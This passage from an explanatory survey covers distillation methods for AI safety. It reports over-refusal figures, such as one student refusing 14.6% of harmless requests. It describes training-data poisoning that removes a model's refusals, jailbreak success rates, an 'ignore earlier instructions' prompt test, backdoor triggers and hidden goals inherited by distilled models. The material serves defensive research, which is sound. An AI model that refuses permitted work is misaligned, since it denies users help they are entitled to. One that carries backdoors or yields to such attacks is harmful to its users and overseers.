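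The other problem is that the extra instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its refusals. About 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the divergence between teacher and student. Of these, 29.0% concerned safety, such as a switch from "The" to "Wait" or from "make" to "check", and they accounted for 48.3% of the group's divergence. The rest were mostly punctuation, common words and changes of phrasing. EOPSA trains only on the safety tokens, because the others would teach the student a new style without making it safer.

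Those shares apply only to the high-divergence group. Over all the text that students wrote during training, the safety tokens made up 1.5% of tokens and 7.3% of the divergence. The measurements on the small group imply a share of divergence closer to 40%. The gap may exist because the student's refusals become more like the teacher's as training continues. With either figure, EOPSA discards most of the teacher's signal.

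The table averages results over Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. It includes ThinkSafe and STAR-1, which Liu and colleagues tested under the same conditions.

| Method | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 43.0% | 0.9% | 68.0% |
| STAR-1 | 9.0% | 21.7% | 65.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 19.0% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| On-policy, all tokens | 15.6% | 5.4% | 66.8% |
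| EOPSA | 4.9% | 9.0% | 67.6% |

EOPSA students gave the fewest harmful answers and lost the least reasoning ability, but they refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as ThinkSafe students. The DeepSeek student refused 14.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.4% before training. This may be because EOPSA's loss uses only harmful prompts, whereas ThinkSafe also trains on ordinary answers to harmless ones.

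Token selection reduced harmful answers more than early stopping did. After ordinary on-policy training, 16.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were harmful. Early stopping alone lowered this to 13.9%, token selection alone to 10.8%, and both together to 8.9%. Training only on tokens that signal an intention to check for risk, which averaged fewer than one per example, lowered the rate to 10.7%.

### Separate teachers for safety and skill

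A developer may also need to repair a model that someone has deliberately made unsafe. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who hides 1,500 harmful examples in a training set for a useful skill, such as writing database queries in SQL. The trained model has the skill but also answers harmful requests. Restoring the old weights to undo the attack could remove the skill too.

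Their method, ROPD, uses the original model as the safety teacher and the compromised model as the task teacher. The student starts as a copy of the compromised model. It learns from the safety teacher's probabilities on harmful prompts and from the task teacher's on SQL prompts. The loss is a forward KL over the teacher's most probable tokens, with all other tokens combined into one extra entry. Guo and colleagues call the method on-policy, but their published algorithm trains on a fixed set of examples and has no step in which the student generates text.

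The attacker and the defender may use different prompt formats. The table shows attacks in a format the attacker invented, followed by repairs in the model's own chat format or a plain one. Each test uses the same format as the repair. Each cell gives SQL accuracy, then the jailbreak success rate, except in the column for the original model.

| Model | Compromised | Repaired, chat | Repaired, plain | Original model's jailbreak rate, chat / plain |
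|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61%, 65% | 61%, 2% | 49%, 19% | 2% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68%, 60% | 72%, 11% | 56%, 28% | 9% / 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71%, 63% | 67%, 5% | 46%, 7% | 2% / 7% |

The repair removed most of the harm in the chat format with little or no loss of skill, but it lowered SQL accuracy by 12 to 24 points in the plain format. In both formats, the repaired model was almost exactly as safe as the original, so the student inherited the safety teacher's weakness on plain prompts along with its refusals. A rival method that corrects internal activations did about as well in the chat format, but in the plain format it left Llama-2 with 10% accuracy and a 41% jailbreak success rate.

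The table leaves out tests in the attacker's own format, where the risk is greatest. Guo and colleagues also ran those tests, and report that ROPD lowered jailbreak success in both the attacker's format and the defender's. A mismatch between the two formats still weakened ROPD, but much less than it weakened the methods they compared it with. They measured SQL accuracy and harmful answers but not general reasoning or over-refusal.

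### What the successful methods have in common

Each successful method trains the student on output from a model that refuses plainly. The improved R1 prompt forbids any discussion of alternatives, ThinkSafe tells the copy that the request is harmful, and SafeSteer's teacher refuses every request. The failed attempts trained on whatever a generally safe model wrote, relying on each answer being acceptable as a whole. A student learns from each token, so an answer that is safe overall can still teach it to engage with harmful requests.

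These methods differ more in how they protect the student's other abilities. ThinkSafe uses the student's own text and harmless examples, SafeSteer and EOPSA limit which tokens can change, and ROPD assigns a second teacher to the skill being protected. Over-refusal was lowest where the student also trained on harmless requests. Using the student as its own teacher seems to help preserve reasoning, but it isn't necessary for safety, because R1 and GPT-4o, given suitable instructions, also made other companies' models much safer.

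The amount of information in the teacher's signal doesn't explain the results either. The multilingual study cites an anonymous submission in which distillation from full probabilities weakened safety even more than distillation from answers. Yet SafeSteer, EOPSA and ROPD all use the teacher's probabilities and improve safety. This may be because SafeSteer and EOPSA apply them only to selected tokens, and ROPD applies the safety teacher only to harmful prompts.

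Most of these methods also rely on refusals the student, or an earlier version of it, could already produce. Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues both note that their methods may not work on a base model without safety training, because an instruction or a steering vector can't bring out knowledge the model lacks. ROPD likewise needs a safe original to copy. These methods are therefore better suited to restoring lost refusals than to teaching a model to refuse for the first time, which would need examples from a more capable teacher or from people.

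## Can a developer choose what the student keeps?

A developer may want the student to lose some of the teacher's abilities. For example, they might want a model that knows general biology but can't help anyone make a pathogen. One approach is unlearning, which means training a finished model to stop showing some knowledge or skill while keeping the rest. Unlearning is usually shallow, so anyone who has the weights can quickly bring the skill back by fine-tuning the model on a little of the removed material. Researchers call this a relearning attack.

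### A skill that stays hidden in the weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether better unlearning would solve this. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the skill to remove. They also trained an oracle of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages, using forward KL, until the outputs were almost identical. Unlearning can't achieve more than this, because the model now behaves like one that never saw Korean. They also trained a second, randomly initialised student to match the oracle.

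The attack on all three models was 500 steps of fine-tuning on about 8 million tokens of Korean, scored by the attacker's best result across ten learning rates. The bilingual model quickly recovered its Korean. The student with random starting weights relearned Korean slowly, at about the oracle's rate. The result was the same in arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

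An invented model with two weights shows how models with nearly identical outputs can differ in this way. Suppose skill at multiplication equals a × b, where a holds the knowledge and b connects it to the output. Training sets both to 1, and unlearning then sets b to 0, which removes the skill but leaves a at 1. If an attacker trains the skill back towards 1 on squared error, the first update to b is proportional to a × (1 − ab), which is 1. A fresh student with almost no skill might start with both weights at 0.1, and the same formula then gives only about 0.1 for each. The attacker only has to restore b in the unlearned model, but has to increase both weights in the student.

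### Unlearning before distillation

Developers don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models suppressed by one of three ordinary unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the model's loss on the unwanted text while lowering it on the rest, MaxEnt pushes its predictions on the unwanted text towards a uniform distribution, and RMU pushes its internal activations on that text in a random direction. The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a network with random starting weights, using all the original training text, including the Korean.

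In every combination, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest student was the one distilled from the RMU teacher on arithmetic, probably because its teacher was poor. After unlearning, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

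A simpler plan is to remove the unwanted material from the transfer set and distil the original teacher, but the teacher's soft targets can still pass that material to the student. In a LessWrong post, also titled *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers imagines a company with data centres in two cities, one of them secret. If the developer deletes every sentence about the secret one, the teacher will still give that city a high probability when it reads a sentence about the other, so the student learns both. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, a student distilled on filtered text still performed well on the removed material. Filtering did work for Korean and English, which share little context.

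*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows that labels left out of the transfer set can leak to a student even when they are random, so that it has no pattern from which to guess them. In the simplest case, the teacher's logit is a weighted sum of the d numbers in each input. The student can recover all d weights from the teacher's logits on d linearly independent inputs, and with those weights it also reproduces the labels that the teacher memorised for inputs outside the transfer set.

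A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that unlearning adds much, because if the unlearned teacher produces noise on harmful text and behaves normally elsewhere, a developer could get the same result by training a classifier to skip the harmful text. One of the researchers replied that small changes in the teacher's probabilities on harmless text are probably important, as we would expect from the data-centre example. Neither had tested their claim.

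### The cost in computing power

In these experiments, distilling into random weights took as many training steps as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

starting weights = (1 − m) × suppressed weights + m × s × random noise

Here m sets the amount of damage, from 0 (none) to 1, and s sets the size of the noise. With m = 0.6 and s = 0.1, for example, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. Distillation then runs until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep, or has made one pass through the training text. The value of m mattered much more than that of s, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

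More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At m = 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the original training text in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training text. The commenter pointed out that even half of that resistance took about 30% of the computing power of full retraining, which he called "brutally expensive". A developer who already plans to distil into fresh weights, though, only has to add the unlearning, which took at most 500 training steps here.

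The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a model that people actually use. The researchers used the WMDP benchmark, whose questions are a proxy for knowledge useful in biological or cyber attacks. UNDO with m = 0.25 slowed relearning in both areas, but its overall trade-off between safety and general ability was no better than that of several rival methods. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, after distillation.

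| Amount of damage, m | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the last model was guessing. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation text, 300 million tokens compared with the 2 trillion Gemma was first trained on. They expect developers with the original data and more computing power to do better, but nobody has shown this at full scale.

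Damage alone doesn't guarantee resistance either. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared many unlearning methods and found that how far a model moves from its original weights doesn't reliably predict resistance, because random damage can move it as far as a well-aimed change. A better predictor was whether the change affected the weights that matter for the unwanted skill and spared the rest.

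Where it is practical, keeping unwanted material out of pretraining gives stronger protection than unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the missing knowledge to a 1.8-billion-parameter model after token-by-token filtering of its training data as after unlearning with RMU. The gap grew with model size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a compromise in which training confines the unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters, and the developer then deletes those parameters. In a test that removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better balance between forgetting and general ability than filtering did.

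A method that takes less compute may be enough if attackers can only type prompts. *DUET* (2026) uses a teacher whose prompt has a prefix that stops it from answering questions on a chosen subject, and trains a student to behave the same way without the prefix. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, telling the models to ignore earlier instructions undid the effect of the prefix but not of the student's training. That test doesn't show whether fine-tuning would undo the training.

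### Would alignment transfer in the same way?

If a student can fail to inherit a skill hidden in its teacher, it might also fail to inherit harmful goals. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether distilling an aligned model, one that behaves as its developer intends, produces an aligned student. One of the researchers answered that the results weakly suggest it does for visible behaviour, such as resisting jailbreaks, and that such behaviour might even become more robust. They were unsure about deeper properties, such as a hidden goal. Even for visible behaviour, students copy refusals reliably only if the transfer set contains them.

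The paper's first author, Bruce Lee, goes further in an essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Lee thinks that if a model gives safe answers but keeps unsafe tendencies in its weights, a student with fresh weights has a better chance of being truly aligned, because it learns only from the answers. He calls this explanation speculative and supports it with experiments on subliminal learning, in which traits failed to pass between models with different starting weights. Tang and Yen's results weaken that support, because their students acquired the teachers' attitudes to harm from ordinary exam answers despite having different starting weights.

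Experiments with backdoors come closer to the case Lee describes. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the prompt. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on text sampled from the teachers inherited little of this backdoor, but students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) added comparison students to separate the teacher's influence from the effect of triggered examples in the training data. For Llama and Gemma, the comparison students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones, so the teacher contributed little. For Qwen, which had the smallest student, the teacher was essential. A developer therefore can't assume that distillation will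 remove a hidden rule, especially if the transfer set may contain the trigger.

### Repairing a student without its transfer set

Often the student is already trained, and the developer or user may have only its weights, since companies don't always disclose how they trained a model or on what data. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct such a student without the original transfer set.

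They start with pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one bad. Asked where fortune cookies come from, for example, the good answer is San Francisco and the bad one is China. Let P(y) be the geometric mean of the probabilities the student gives to the tokens of answer y. Its odds are P(y) / (1 − P(y)), and the preference loss is the average over all pairs of

−log P(good) − w × log σ(r), where r = log [ odds(good) / odds(bad) ]

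The first term makes the good answer more likely. The second term grows when the student prefers the bad answer. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers set the weight w to 0.1.

Training on this loss alone could damage the student's other abilities. Shubham and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for changing the student's predictions on a substitute set of ordinary texts and one for moving its weights. Instead of a long training run, they approximate the solution with a single update:

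new weights = old weights − β × (G + λI)⁻¹ × gradient of the preference loss

β sets the size of the repair and λ the strength of the penalty on moving the weights. G is a matrix that measures how much each change to the weights alters the student's predictions on the substitute texts, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the gradient is equally strong for two weights. If one strongly affects predictions on the substitute texts, with a G value of 0.9, its step is the gradient divided by 1. If the other has no effect on them, its step is the gradient divided by 0.1, so it moves ten times as far. The repair thus changes the student mostly where ordinary text won't reveal the change. For real models G is too large to compute exactly, so the researchers approximate it from 10,000 texts.

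They tested six students. The three GPT-2 students learned to follow instructions from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, and the three Qwen students learned from a teacher with 1.8 billion during pretraining. The table shows results on held-out questions about ethics and truthfulness, using the substitute texts that usually gave the larger gains. The perplexity column shows how the ethics repair changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better throughout.

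| Student | Ethics score | Truthfulness score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 million parameters | −3.36 → −3.60 | 6.55 → 6.39 | 26.54 → 26.71 |
| GPT-2, 340 million | −3.57 → −3.81 | 5.71 → 5.62 | 19.20 → 19.50 |
| GPT-2, 760 million | −3.51 → −3.81 | 6.29 → 5.99 | 16.49 → 16.71 |
| Qwen, 200 million | −3.35 → −3.61 | 5.57 → 5.27 | 41.20 → 41.19 |
| Qwen, 500 million | −3.41 → −3.64 | 5.41 → 5.15 | 34.15 → 34.16 |
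| Qwen, 1.2 billion | −3.42 → −3.71 | 5.25 → 4.93 | 31.56 → 31.67 |

Across both sets of substitute texts, the GPT-2 students improved by 5.32% to 8.55% on ethics and 1.58% to 4.77% on truthfulness. Their perplexity rose by at most 1.56%, which is above the 1% limit given in the abstract. The Qwen students improved by 5.26% to 8.48% on ethics and 3.95% to 6.10% on truthfulness, and their perplexity rose by at most 0.35%.

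These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores are log odds, for which zero is not a natural baseline. The largest GPT-2 student improved by 0.30 on both tests, but this counts as 8.55% on ethics and 4.77% on truthfulness because the starting scores differ. Lower is better, so the score is presumably the log odds of the bad answer against the good one. If so, an improvement of 0.30 cuts those odds by about a quarter, and both percentages understate the change. But even after repair, the student's truthfulness score of 5.99 would mean that it strongly preferred false answers.

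The results also omit the teachers' scores, so they don't show whether distillation caused the weaknesses or whether the repair brought the students closer to their teachers. They don't include preference training without the two penalties, which would show how much the penalties help. Shubham and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and no free-form answers.

This repair needs examples of the bad behaviour. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find traits that nobody has identified, provided that teacher and student share starting weights. The method compares how a student's weights change when it trains on several different datasets from the same teacher. The changes from learning each task differ between datasets, but a trait of the teacher pushes the weights in the same direction every time. The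 developer can exaggerate this common direction to make the trait obvious enough to identify, or remove it from the weights to suppress the trait. In the owl-style experiments, the method recovered the animal preferences without labels and suppressed them with almost no effect on other tasks. An attitude to risk would be a harder test, because it might be difficult to separate from what the student should learn.

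### Reporting what the student lost

Users need to know about a loss even when it doesn't need repair. Wang proposes that distillation papers include a Distillation Loss Statement with eight fields. The table fills them in for an invented assistant that answers nurses' questions about medicines.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Answers nurses' questions in a hospital |
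| Primary metric | 91% on medical exam questions (teacher 92%) |
| Critical abilities outside that metric | Recognising questions that lack essential details |
| Preservation targets | Teacher's requests for more information, included in the transfer set |
| Stress distributions | 500 questions with the patient's age or weight removed |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Student answers 40% of these questions (teacher 15%); privacy not tested |
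| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Shorter explanations; fewer refusals of harmless questions |
| Deployment implication | A pharmacist must check every dose |

Which abilities matter depends on the use. Wang suggests testing a model that has to refuse harmful requests on requests near the line between harmful and harmless, and on jailbreaks in several languages. For a coding agent, he suggests testing on failed fixes and runs that the student produced itself.

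Wang answers five objections. He agrees that distillation has always been lossy, but thinks developers should still name the losses that matter. He says narrow, low-risk uses may need only a short statement. Because measuring losses costs money and teams would do it differently, he standardises the questions and sets no pass marks. Developers can't see the probabilities of a teacher available only through a commercial service, but they can still sample its answers and test when it refuses. Some differences are improvements, so the form has an entry for intended differences.

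Because the developer decides which abilities are critical, it could list only those its student model kept. The field for unmeasured losses helps only if the developer fills it in candidly. Outside testers could check the developer's statement, but only for abilities they think to test.

Wang supports his claim that papers neglect these losses with a list of 50 works, sorted by whether they mainly show what a student kept or reveal what it lost. Many aren't distillation experiments, including papers on over-refusal, calibration and how to document datasets. The list shows that researchers can measure many kinds of loss, but it can't show what share of distillation papers omit them.

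Wang's statement has a precedent in model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model. A model card describes a finished model, whereas Wang's statement describes the change from teacher to student. But the statement has no field for the student's starting model or for a control student, and the tests of DeepSeek-R1's students lacked the same information. A developer needs a control to find out whether another recipe would have kept more, though a buyer choosing between teacher and student does not.
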